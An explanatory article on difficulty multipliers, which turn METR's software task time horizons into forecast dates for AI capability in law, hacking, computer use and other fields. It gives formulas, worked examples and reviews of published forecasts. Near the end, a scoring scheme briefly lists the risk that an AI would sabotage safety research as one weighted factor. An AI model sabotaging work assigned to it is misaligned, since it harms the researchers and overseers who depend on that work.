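# Using difficulty multipliers to turn AI capability measurements in software into forecasts for other fields

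## What is measured in software, and what is a difficulty multiplier?

A difficulty multiplier is a number that forecasters use to turn a measurement of artificial intelligence (AI) capability in one field into an estimate for another. Evaluators have good measurements of how long a task AI models can finish in software engineering. They have far fewer for law, biology or ordinary office work, though people often want forecast dates for these fields. A forecaster can estimate how many times harder one of these fields is for AI than software, then divide the software figure by that multiplier. Software is then the *reference field*, and the field being forecast is the *target field*.

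Researchers measured AI capability in software first partly because a computer can run code and check that it works thousands of times, without anyone having to pay an expert to read each answer. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do on their own, does much of the measuring. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of results for leading models, describes the tasks as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a clear criterion of success that a program can check.

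### The time horizon, step by step

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method for measuring it.

The study began with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 take a person between a minute and 30 hours, and the last seven were machine learning research problems of eight hours each. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a script that does the conversion. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing stock trades run about 30 times faster.

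Kwa and colleagues then used more than 800 *human baselines*, which are timed human attempts at a task, to measure how long the tasks take people. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made these attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts (the *n*th root of the product of *n* times). One very slow person raises this figure less than they would raise an ordinary average. For the 21 tasks without a baseline, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

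Next, each model attempted each of the same tasks about eight times, inside a program that let it run commands and use tools. The researchers counted every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, they set the pass mark at human performance.

Models fail more often on longer tasks, and the last step is to fit a curve to that decline. The curve is a logistic one:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log2 h − log2 t)))

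Here t is the human length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the *slope*. Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that best match the model's record of successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, which is why h is called the 50% horizon. The slope is how much the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall each time the task length doubles.

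A model with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task. A one-hour task is one doubling shorter, so the chance is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 65%. For a half-hour task it is 77%. The chance falls to 35% at four hours and 23% at eight. This decline is gradual, so the model sometimes finishes tasks much longer than its horizon and sometimes fails at much shorter ones.

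A horizon's *reliability level* is the success probability used to define it, and 50% is a convention. The model in the example has a two-hour 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon is only about 24 minutes, a fifth as long. This ratio is typical. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69 in the formula. A forecaster who cares about work that is right most of the time should start from the 80% horizon. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take a large number of very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

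The time a task takes humans predicts difficulty well across the whole suite but rather poorly for any one task, so a model's success rate on a task near its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third. On the rest, its results varied from run to run.

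Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 models on a later suite of 228 tasks. A version of the curve with one slope for all models predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures than METR's original version, which has a separate slope for each model. This makes forecasting easier because, as models improve, the curve shifts towards longer tasks but keeps roughly the same shape.

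The two statisticians also dropped the formula's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, and found that difficulty hardly rises as human time goes from about 2 to 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

### How long the horizon is now

The 2025 study's numbers are now mainly of historical interest. It estimated a time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (early 2025). Over those six years, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. The *doubling time* has since shortened. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026 and based on 228 tasks, reports a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months, for models released since 2023.

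By then METR had too few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those; the other lengths were estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how this made the results less certain. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the existing tasks.

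The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This puts the current software horizon at around 40 hours, though forecasts should treat that as a round figure from press coverage.

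| Measurement | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240) | 3.4 times |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update, as reported by Faisal | recent models | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

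The last column is simple arithmetic on the one before it, and it shows how much the choice of period matters. (Press accounts do not always keep the figures apart. Newsroom America attaches a four-month doubling to METR's original chart, where the study behind that chart found seven.)

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their current level. In a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR's analysis treats as exactly known. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised them by 28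 to 47%. An error that lengthens or shortens every task by the same proportion shifts all the models' horizons together, so it doesn't affect the growth rate, but it does change the current horizon, which is the figure that a difficulty multiplier divides.

### What the horizon does not mean

The hours in a 40-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long a model spends on it. METR finds that on tasks they complete, AI systems are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up in stages.

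METR does not count many small jobs as one long task. For example, it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task in its sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier work can understand.

The horizon also does not show that AI can automate every job made up of tasks of that length. It covers a narrow range of fields, and the people METR timed had no prior context for each task. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who has worked on the project for years might need much less time. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and aiming at results that no program can score.

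### The difficulty multiplier

The *difficulty multiplier*, m, is the number by which one divides the reference field's time horizon to get the target field's:

target horizon = software horizon / m

Suppose a forecaster judges that contract work is ten times harder for AI than software, so m = 10. If the software horizon is 40 hours, the contract horizon is four hours, and the forecaster expects today's best models to succeed about half the time on contract work that takes a lawyer half a day. To forecast when the contract horizon will reach a given length, the forecaster works out how many more doublings it needs and multiplies that number by the doubling time.

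A field is "harder" here only if models do worse in it than in software on tasks that take people equally long, and the multiplier measures how much worse. It doesn't include difficulty for people, because the time people need for a task already reflects that. A field in which models do better than in software has a multiplier below 1.

Multiplying a task's length by m gives the length of an equally hard software task. If m = 10, a four-hour contract task is as hard for a model as a 40-hour software task. In the logistic formula, this means replacing t with m × t. With a slope of 0.6, a multiplier of 10 lowers the log-odds of success by about 2, so a model with an even chance on a software task has roughly a 12% chance on a contract task of the same length.

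That calculation uses the software slope for contracts. If success falls faster or more slowly with task length in the target field than in software, the multiplier at 80% reliability will differ from the one at 50%, so a multiplier needs to be stated with its reliability level. Mixing reliability levels causes a larger error. Dividing a 50% software horizon by an 80% contract horizon gives a multiplier four to six times too large if contracts have about the same slope as software. The people who set the human times also have to be comparable. If newcomers set the times in software and experienced lawyers set them for contracts, the multiplier will include the difference in experience as well as the difference between the fields.

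The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found makes multipliers less reliable when they are calculated from older models, such as GPT-4 from 2023, which has a software horizon of about four minutes. Two models with software horizons of 3 and 30 minutes differ little in ability, so they might well have about the same horizon in a target field, but the multipliers calculated from them would differ by a factor of ten. This matters less for comparisons that use recent models, whose software horizons are far above half an hour.

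Published forecasts rarely use the word "multiplier". Many give a *lag*, the calendar time by which the target field trails software. Others give a gap, or the length of software task a model would have to manage before it could do the target work. To compare these forecasts, a reader has to convert them to one form, and converting a lag into a multiplier also requires a doubling time.

Where the target field has timed tasks of its own, m can be calculated by dividing one measurement by another. Most fields have no such tasks. To get them, someone would have to write tasks with an agreed standard of success, pay professionals to do them against the clock, run the models, and mark the results, as was done for software. METR's first suite took over 2,500 hours of human attempts, even though the marking was automatic. A legal brief needs another lawyer to mark it, and an experiment in biology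 may take weeks to show whether it worked.

Without such tasks, the forecaster has to estimate the multiplier by judgment. Models' scores on examination questions in the field can inform the estimate, as can how easy it is to check success there, but neither gives a multiplier by itself. Ease of checking matters because much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding answers that pass a check. This is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to show. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so two careful forecasters could choose very different multipliers for the same field.

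## How does a software measurement become a date for another field?

To turn a multiplier into a date, a forecaster also needs the time horizon h and its doubling time D, both measured on software tasks, and a *threshold length* L. L is the length of task in the target field that the forecaster treats as the milestone. For contract work, L might be the 40 hours that a lawyer spends on a large agreement.

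If the software horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, it will be h × 2^(t/D) after t months. Dividing by m gives the horizon in the target field:

target horizon after t months = (h / m) × 2^(t/D)

The milestone arrives when this horizon equals L, which happens when 2^(t/D) = m × L / h. The base-2 logarithm of the right-hand side is the number of doublings still needed, and multiplying it by D converts it to months:

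t = D × log2(m × L / h)

The formula gives t in months from the date of the measurement, so if the measured horizon is six months old, six of those months have already passed. If m × L is smaller than h, t is negative and the formula puts the milestone before that date.

### A worked example

For illustration, this example uses h = 16 hours, D = 4 months, L = 160 hours (four 40-hour weeks) and a multiplier of m = 20.

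Dividing 16 hours by 20 gives a current horizon of 0.8 hours, or 48 minutes, in the target field. To reach 160 hours, it has to grow 200-fold, which takes log2 200, or about 7.64, doublings. At four months each, these doublings take about 31 months.

If the field were no harder than software (m = 1), the horizon would only have to grow tenfold, from 16 hours to 160. That is 3.32 doublings, or about 13 months. So a multiplier of 20 delays the milestone by 17 months. It doesn't make the wait 20 times longer, because the logarithm turns the multiplication into an addition:

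t = D × log2(L / h) + D × log2 m

The first term is the wait until the software horizon reaches L. The second is the extra wait for the harder field, which depends only on m and D.

In recent press figures for software, the horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. With those figures, the same threshold is about 7 months away for m = 1 and 23 months away for m = 20.

The same arithmetic works for any quantity that grows exponentially towards a required level. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) applies it to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI doubled their speed, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that programmers would become dispensable at a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The resulting date is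 May 2028, counting from August 2026.

### Choosing h, D and L

The reference horizon can come from the latest model or from a line fitted through many models, and these can give different dates. If the software horizon starts at o3's 110 minutes and doubles every 207 days, it reaches 167 hours in late 2028. Kwa and colleagues extended their fitted line and got a later central estimate, mid-2029, because o3 was above the line. A record-setting model may be ahead of the trend, but a line fitted to several years of data will be too low if growth has sped up.

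The forecast also depends on which software tasks the horizon describes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) predicted horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. If h were 2,000 hours (a working year) instead of 40, a forecast with D = 4 months would be almost two years earlier. A multiplier estimated against METR's tasks would be far too small to use with the longer horizon.

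An error in the human times has a smaller effect. ErnestScribbler found a factor of 2.3 for a systematic error in those times, which shifts the forecast date by about five months at D = 4.

The main choice in estimating the doubling time is how far back to look. When Cotra made her January forecast for the end of 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her guess to 24 in case growth had sped up. A four-month doubling time would have given 40 hours from the same start, which is about the horizon now reported in the press.

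The forecast date also depends on which tasks are in the suite. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The trend became steeper because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Over the 7.64 doublings in the example, the shorter doubling time makes the forecast date five months earlier.

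L is the task length chosen as the milestone, and this choice can matter as much as the multiplier. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, extends METR's trend to a working day (8 hours), week (40), month (167) and year (2,000). Going from a day to a year takes almost exactly eight doublings, or 32 months at D = 4, which is nearly twice the delay from a multiplier of 20.

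L has to be in working hours, because human task times are measured in working hours. A calendar month has about 730 hours, and using that figure for a month-long task would add nearly nine months to the forecast. The doubling time, however, is in calendar months.

### Four ways to state the same gap

Forecasters state the judgement behind m in at least four forms. This table puts the worked example into each of them.

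| Form | Formula | In the example | How to get m back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shorter horizon in the target field | h / m | 48 minutes, against 16 hours in software | Divide the software horizon by the target horizon |
| A longer software-equivalent task | m × task length | An 8-hour task is as hard as a 160-hour software task | Divide the software length by the task's own length |
| A lag | D × log2 m | 17 months behind software | Calculate 2^(lag / D) |
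| A higher required horizon on the software scale | m × L | 3,200 hours of software work, not 160 | Divide the required horizon by L |

The second and fourth forms use the same multiplication, but the second describes any task in the field, while the fourth describes only the milestone. All four forms lead to the same date. For instance, the software horizon has to grow 200-fold, from 16 hours to 3,200 hours, which takes 31 months.

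METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that in early 2025, models' time horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were about 50 times shorter than in software, mathematics and science questions. It also puts computer use about two years behind those fields, with a similar doubling time. These two figures describe the same gap, since a factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings (log2 50), which take about 23 months at four months each.

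Other authors give only a ratio. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for work inside the companies. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the doubling time D is four months, these ratios imply lags of 20 and 21 months.

The fourth form is common in forecasts of when AI will take over programming at AI companies. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland thought this would take a horizon of six months on real work, measured by how long the best people take, or ten years on METR's scale. These are about 1,000 and 20,000 hours of working time, so the implied multiplier is 20. Here it covers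 the difference between METR's software tasks and real software work, and part of it allows for METR's use of less expert people who were new to the code.

The formula shows how changing the required horizon moves the forecast date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April 2026 that Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he required for automated coding from three years to one year. With his doubling time of four months, this brings the date forward by about six months. The update doesn't say whether he now thought the work was shorter or the gap between METR's tasks and real work was smaller. The date is the same either way because the formula contains only the product m × L.

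The multiplier implied by a lag varies widely with the doubling time. A lag of 17 months implies a multiplier of about 50 if the doubling time is three months, about 20 if it is four, and about 5 if it is seven. Converting a published lag into a multiplier therefore requires the doubling time its author had in mind.

### What the formula assumes

The formula relies on four assumptions about the two fields. The figures below use the worked example and a slope of 0.6.

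- All the horizons are at the same reliability level. If h is a 50% horizon but the milestone requires 80% reliability, the forecast date is about nine months too early.
- The chance of success falls equally fast with task length in both fields. If the slope in the target field were 0.3, a multiplier of 20 at 50% reliability would become about 100 at 80%.
- Both horizons double at the same rate. If the target field's horizon took eight months to double, the wait would be 61 months instead of 31, and the multiplier would grow from 20 to 57 in the first year.
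- The people who set the human times are comparable. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems, so if h comes from newcomers and L from experienced staff, the date could be 9 to 17 months too early.

The formula also needs human time to be a sensible measure of difficulty in both fields. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of METR's measure, questions whether a common unit of time can describe difficulties as varied as those involved in discovering the laws of electromagnetism. If more than half the models tested in a field have a slope below 0.25, METR treats the link between human time and success as too weak for a horizon to mean much. Such a field has no usable horizon from which to calculate a multiplier.

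Even when two fields grow at the same rate, that rate may change. Lifland and Jurkovic gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In that case, n doublings take

t = 10 × D × (1 − 0.9^n)

Their forecast started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025. Reaching Lifland's threshold of ten years takes 16.3 doublings, which is 73 months if each doubling takes 4.5 months, or 37 months if the doubling time shrinks. Lifland's multiplier of 20 adds 19 months if the doubling time is constant, but less than five if it shrinks, because the extra doublings come last, when they are quickest. The published simulation also let AI speed up research, and Lifland's median date was August 2027.

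There is some evidence that progress is accelerating. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If this speedup halved the doubling time in the worked example from the start, the wait would fall from 31 months to 15. A forecaster who expects the doubling time to shrink over time should calculate the length of each doubling separately and add the lengths together.

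### Counting the same obstacle twice

Because the formula multiplies m by L, a forecaster who raises both to account for the same obstacle counts it twice. Suppose she thinks a typical contract job takes a lawyer 40 hours, but sets L at 160 because real deals are messy. She then raises the multiplier m from 5 to 20 for the same reason. Each change is a factor of four, or two doublings, so at D = 4 months each adds eight months to the forecast. She has added 16 months for a problem she meant to count as eight.

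She can avoid this by using L only for facts about people and m only for facts about models. Messiness may affect both. Any extra time it adds for a lawyer belongs in L, and any increase in how often models fail, compared with software tasks of the same length, belongs in m.

Forecasters can easily count the time needed to acquire background knowledge twice. Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month threshold partly because new employees begin to finish learning the job and produce value after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon could learn the context as a new employee does. The threshold already allows for this learning, so a forecaster who also includes the contractors' factor of 5 to 18 in the multiplier, because models lack context, counts it again. Lifland and Jurkovic similarly argue that familiarity with a project matters less on long tasks, since there is time to acquire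 it.

Using a published required horizon as L can lead to the same mistake. Lifland's required horizon of ten years already includes a multiplier of 20, so multiplying it again for the difficulty of real work counts that difficulty twice.

Lifland and Jurkovic's second method corrects for overlap. It starts from an AI that does very well on a set of machine learning research tasks, then adds up the months needed to overcome each remaining obstacle. For large codebases, Lifland judged the increase in code to be equivalent to making the task four times larger. On METR's tasks the amount of code grows in proportion to task length, so this meant two doublings of task length, or six months at three months per doubling. He then halved the figure to three months, because models would learn to handle more code faster if the tasks weren't also getting harder in other ways. He added only 1.4 months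 for working on several connected projects at once, since the earlier steps already covered most of the skills needed.

### A date for a capability is not a date for adoption

The formula gives the date when a model should have an even chance of completing tasks of length L. Employers may start using models for that work much later, or never. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes its dates as "not a forecast of product replacement" and does not predict when buyers will abandon their software suppliers.

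Forecasts can estimate AI's capability separately from the practical limits on its use. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), for example, gives two scores for how much time AI could save on tasks from O\*NET, a database of occupations. The first assumes ideal use and no cost, regulatory or organisational barriers. The second allows for a typical employer's constraints, including installation and training costs, licensing, liability and privacy rules.

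A barrier such as a law that requires a licensed lawyer to sign a document needs a separate delay in the forecast, in months or years, based on how quickly the rule might change. It doesn't belong in the difficulty multiplier, m, because each doubling of the model's horizon cancels a factor of two in m, while the law stays in force however long the horizon gets.

Cost and speed need a separate adjustment if the milestone depends on them. Lifland and Jurkovic added a median of four months for their superhuman coder to become fast and cheap enough. They also subtracted about one month, because METR had measured public models and companies may have better ones in-house. A forecast of when the public can use a capability shouldn't include that subtraction.

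## Where do the multipliers come from, and how good are the judgements?

Very few forecasters have published a multiplier for each of several fields. The closest example is probably *Designing a job displacement model*, an article about a website that estimates when AI might take over a visitor's job. The website starts from METR's software trend and slows it with "domain friction multipliers". Software jobs get almost no friction, while jobs in law, operations and traditional engineering get more. The article doesn't give the values, which are in the website's code and in sliders that visitors can move.

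The article attributes the extra friction to regulation, liability and less structured work. Only less structured work makes a task harder for a model. Regulation and liability slow employers down, and the website adds a separate delay for slow-moving employers, including those in regulated industries. A forecast for a lawyer may therefore count the same rules twice.

Most other forecasters have judged a ratio only for the one field they cared about, or have ranked fields without estimating how far apart they are.

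### Ways to ask for a number

The simplest way to get a multiplier is to have someone estimate it directly. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) used data from hacking competitions to forecast AI performance on real hacking, where there is little data. Competition problems are chosen to be solvable, but Dean guessed that a team attacking a real system would have to try about five approaches, each taking equally long, before one worked. He therefore divided the competition time horizon by five, so an AI that solves every competition problem up to 25 hours long has a horizon of five hours on real hacking. A security expert who thinks the usual number of attempts is two, or twenty, can use that number instead and get a different forecast.

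Besides applying the factor of five, Dean treated solving all competition problems of a given length as equal to solving half of real hacking tasks, because real tasks have vaguer goals. A reader who copied only the factor of five would miss the part of the gap that he accounted for by changing the reliability level.

Paired comparisons make the question more concrete. The forecaster describes a four-hour contract task and a four-hour software task to an expert, and asks which one a current model is more likely to finish. If the expert picks the software task, the forecaster replaces it with longer ones until the expert can't choose. If that happens at 32 hours, m is 8. Repeating this with other contract tasks shows how much the ratio varies within the field. But the expert has to know both fields and what current models can do.

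A third approach is to score the features that seem to make work easy or hard for AI, such as clear feedback, plentiful data, physical steps and the need for new ideas. Feedback is a popular choice because, as Redwood Research explains, an AI that can keep testing its work gets many chances to recover from confusion and bad decisions, so its poor judgement does less damage.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores 17,893 work tasks by how well reinforcement learning could teach them to an AI. The 43.9% of tasks that fail a test of physical feasibility get zero. The rest get marks from 1 to 10 on several features. The lowest average marks were for how much a task varies from one case to the next (4.4) and how easily someone can verify the result (5.2), so these were the most common obstacles.

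Such scores rank tasks by difficulty, but they aren't multipliers. A task that scores 30 should be harder for AI than one that scores 60, but the scores don't show whether it is twice as hard or 200 times as hard. To convert scores into multipliers, a forecaster would need to use fields with measured horizons to work out how many doublings each point corresponds to.

The list of features can also go out of date. Economists have used such expert scores for more than a decade, and some early schemes treated creative skill as a barrier to automation. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that this barrier may matter much less now that AI can generate text and images. Some of those schemes also scored whole occupations, which hides differences between their tasks. Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* favours scoring individual tasks for that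 reason.

The last method is to estimate each difference between the fields separately and multiply the results. If vaguer instructions make contract work twice as hard for AI, missing feedback makes it three times as hard, and scarce data makes it one and a half times as hard, m is 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9. A critic can then reject one factor and keep the others. However, this method risks counting an obstacle twice, and errors in the factors multiply. If each factor could be double or half its true value, three errors in the same direction could make m eight times too large or too small.

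### Why ratios need a geometric average

Suppose three experts give multipliers of 2, 10 and 50 for the same field. Their ordinary average is 20.7. The same opinions can be expressed by saying that the target horizon is 0.5, 0.1 or 0.02 of the software horizon. These fractions average 0.207, which is equivalent to a multiplier of only 4.8. The average shouldn't depend on which form the experts use.

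The geometric mean doesn't have this problem. For the multipliers it is the cube root of 2 × 10 × 50, which is 10, and for the fractions it is 0.1, which is equivalent to a multiplier of 10. It also corresponds to the average of the lags that the multipliers imply. With a doubling time of four months, the three lags are 4, 13.3 and 22.6 months, and their average is 13.3 months, the same as the lag for m = 10.

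METR averages human task times in the same way, and METR (2026) estimates that an ordinary mean would raise those averages by about 25%. Using an ordinary mean would make a bigger difference for judged multipliers, because they vary more.

A geometric mean fails if one expert thinks AI will never do the work, because that answer is effectively an infinite multiplier. The median still works. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* uses medians to combine researchers' forecasts, partly because taking the median of the probabilities gives the same result as taking the median of the dates. With either average, it is also worth publishing the individual answers, because answers of 2, 10 and 50 average to 10, just as three answers of 10 do, but reflect much more uncertainty.

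### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report was an early and influential forecast that used a judged length of this kind. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, using comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain, and then estimated when developers could afford that much.

One of her inputs was the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to find out whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Feedback is immediate when a model predicts the next word of a text, but could take years per attempt when it is learning to found a company. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that developers mostly train on short tasks because these are easy to grade and take little time or computing power.

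In Cotra's model, the computation needed rises in proportion to this length. A year has about 32 million seconds, so a horizon of one year requires 32 million times as much computation as a horizon of one second. She expected effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, growth by a factor of 32 million takes 13 or 14 years. The judged length works like a difficulty multiplier, because it multiplies a requirement and exponential growth turns that increase into a delay.

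Cotra's central forecast was for the 2050s, which now looks far too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. The forecast also contained some smaller errors, and effective computation actually grew 10.7-fold a year. When John Crox put the newer growth figures into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

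The horizon lengths added much less error to the forecast. Cotra considered horizons from seconds to years, and the extremes roughly cancelled out. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the brain-based estimate with a horizon of hours to days would have barely changed the forecast. This may have been luck, but it supports spreading a judgement over a wide range when nobody knows the right value. Cotra did not spread the growth rate over a similarly wide range. She wrote that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress, and she relied mainly on one paper about image recognition.

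### The judged gaps in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 about how AI might develop over the following years. In its timelines forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic used judgement to set the required horizon for a superhuman coder and to estimate the gaps between a benchmark and real work.

The estimate that the required horizon is ten years on METR's scale is Lifland's alone. His 80% interval runs from one month to 1,200 years, so he gave a 10% chance to a value below that range and 10% to one above it. The upper end means that success on METR's tasks might be a very poor guide to success on real ones, not that anyone has a task that takes 1,200 years. Jurkovic estimated a month and a half, with a range from 16 hours to two working years.

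Lifland's estimate of six months for real work also had a range, from one week to 12 years. Dividing the low end of the METR-scale range by the low end of this one gives a multiplier of about 4, and dividing high end by high end gives 100, compared with the central 20. That assumes the two estimates rise and fall together. If the multiplier were independent of the length of real work, its 80% range would have to be much wider to produce the same METR-scale range, from below 1 to about 700.

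Lifland's central figure is 80 times Jurkovic's, a difference of 6.3 doublings, or 28 months at their shared estimate of 4.5 months per doubling. Both still got a median date in 2027 from this method because their simulation let progress speed up.

Their second method adds up the months needed to get from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, to real work. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave their own estimates. The table shows medians in months at the 2024 rate of AI progress, with 80% intervals in brackets.

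| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding projects of about a month | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 (1 to 125) | 12.7 (1.7 to 48) | Required horizon and doubling time |
| Large codebases | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 11 (2.4 to 33.9) | Amount of code in METR's tasks |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 18.3 (1.7 to 58) | How much models lose on RE-Bench if they can't make several attempts and keep the best |
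| Several connected projects | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 (0.5 to 3) | 2 (0.7 to 5.3) | Small, because of overlap with earlier gaps |
| Specialised work inside an AI company | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 (0.1 to 2) | 2.4 (0.5 to 4.7) | Extra training for a specific use is usually quick |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 (1 to 36) | 13.5 (4.5 to 36) | Past falls in the price of AI |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 14.7 (2 to 58.8) | Allowance for unknown obstacles |

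Lifland's estimate for feedback shows how much judgement can go into a single row. He guessed that taking away a model's repeated attempts would set progress back by 1 to 18 months. He thought this covered only 5% to 50% of the gap to work that is very hard to evaluate, so he scaled the estimate up. Then he multiplied by 10% to 50%, because an AI that could already manage huge coding projects would have learned to cope with most of the problem. He asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine the ranges, and it gave roughly 0.8 to 45 months.

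The answer can be checked by hand by multiplying the geometric midpoints of the three ranges. Scaling up from 5% to 50% means multiplying by 2 to 20. (The published explanation has "2 to 10", which looks like a slip, since it would give about four months.) The midpoints are then 4.2 months, 6.3 and 0.22, and their product is about 6 months, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 45 months. The arithmetic is correct, but the three ranges are still guesses.

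Converting the table to multipliers makes the disagreement look much larger. Task length belongs in L and cost needs its own adjustment, so both are left out here. The median lags for the other five gaps add up to about 18 months for Lifland, 11 for Jurkovic and 48 for FutureSearch. At four months per doubling, these lags correspond to multipliers of roughly 20, 6 and 4,400. Lifland's multiplier is close to the 20 implied by his required horizons. The FutureSearch forecasters might well have given a much lower figure than 4,400 if someone had asked them for a ratio, because four years sounds like an ordinary delay and few people would convert it into twelve doublings in their heads. A forecaster should show experts the ratios their lags imply, or the lags their ratios imply, before accepting either.

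### Ranking fields without a multiplier

Sometimes the order in which fields advance matters more than the dates. One forecaster wanted to know whether AI would speed up research on AI safety or on AI capabilities first, and scored five areas of each from 1 to 10 on seven factors. The forecaster gave the largest weights, 2.5 each, to the quality of feedback and to whether labour or computing power limits the research. The need for new ideas had a weight of 1.5, task length had a weight of 1, and access to data, companies' incentives and the risk that an AI would sabotage the work had smaller weights. The scores combined the forecaster's judgement with ratings from three AI models.

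Capabilities research averaged 6.45, compared with 5.21 for safety. The software that lets models act as agents scored highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory, which has little clear feedback and depends on new ideas, scored lowest, at 4.04. Improving the algorithms for a model's initial training was the exception among the capabilities areas. It scored 5.37, below three of the safety areas, because it needs so much computing power.

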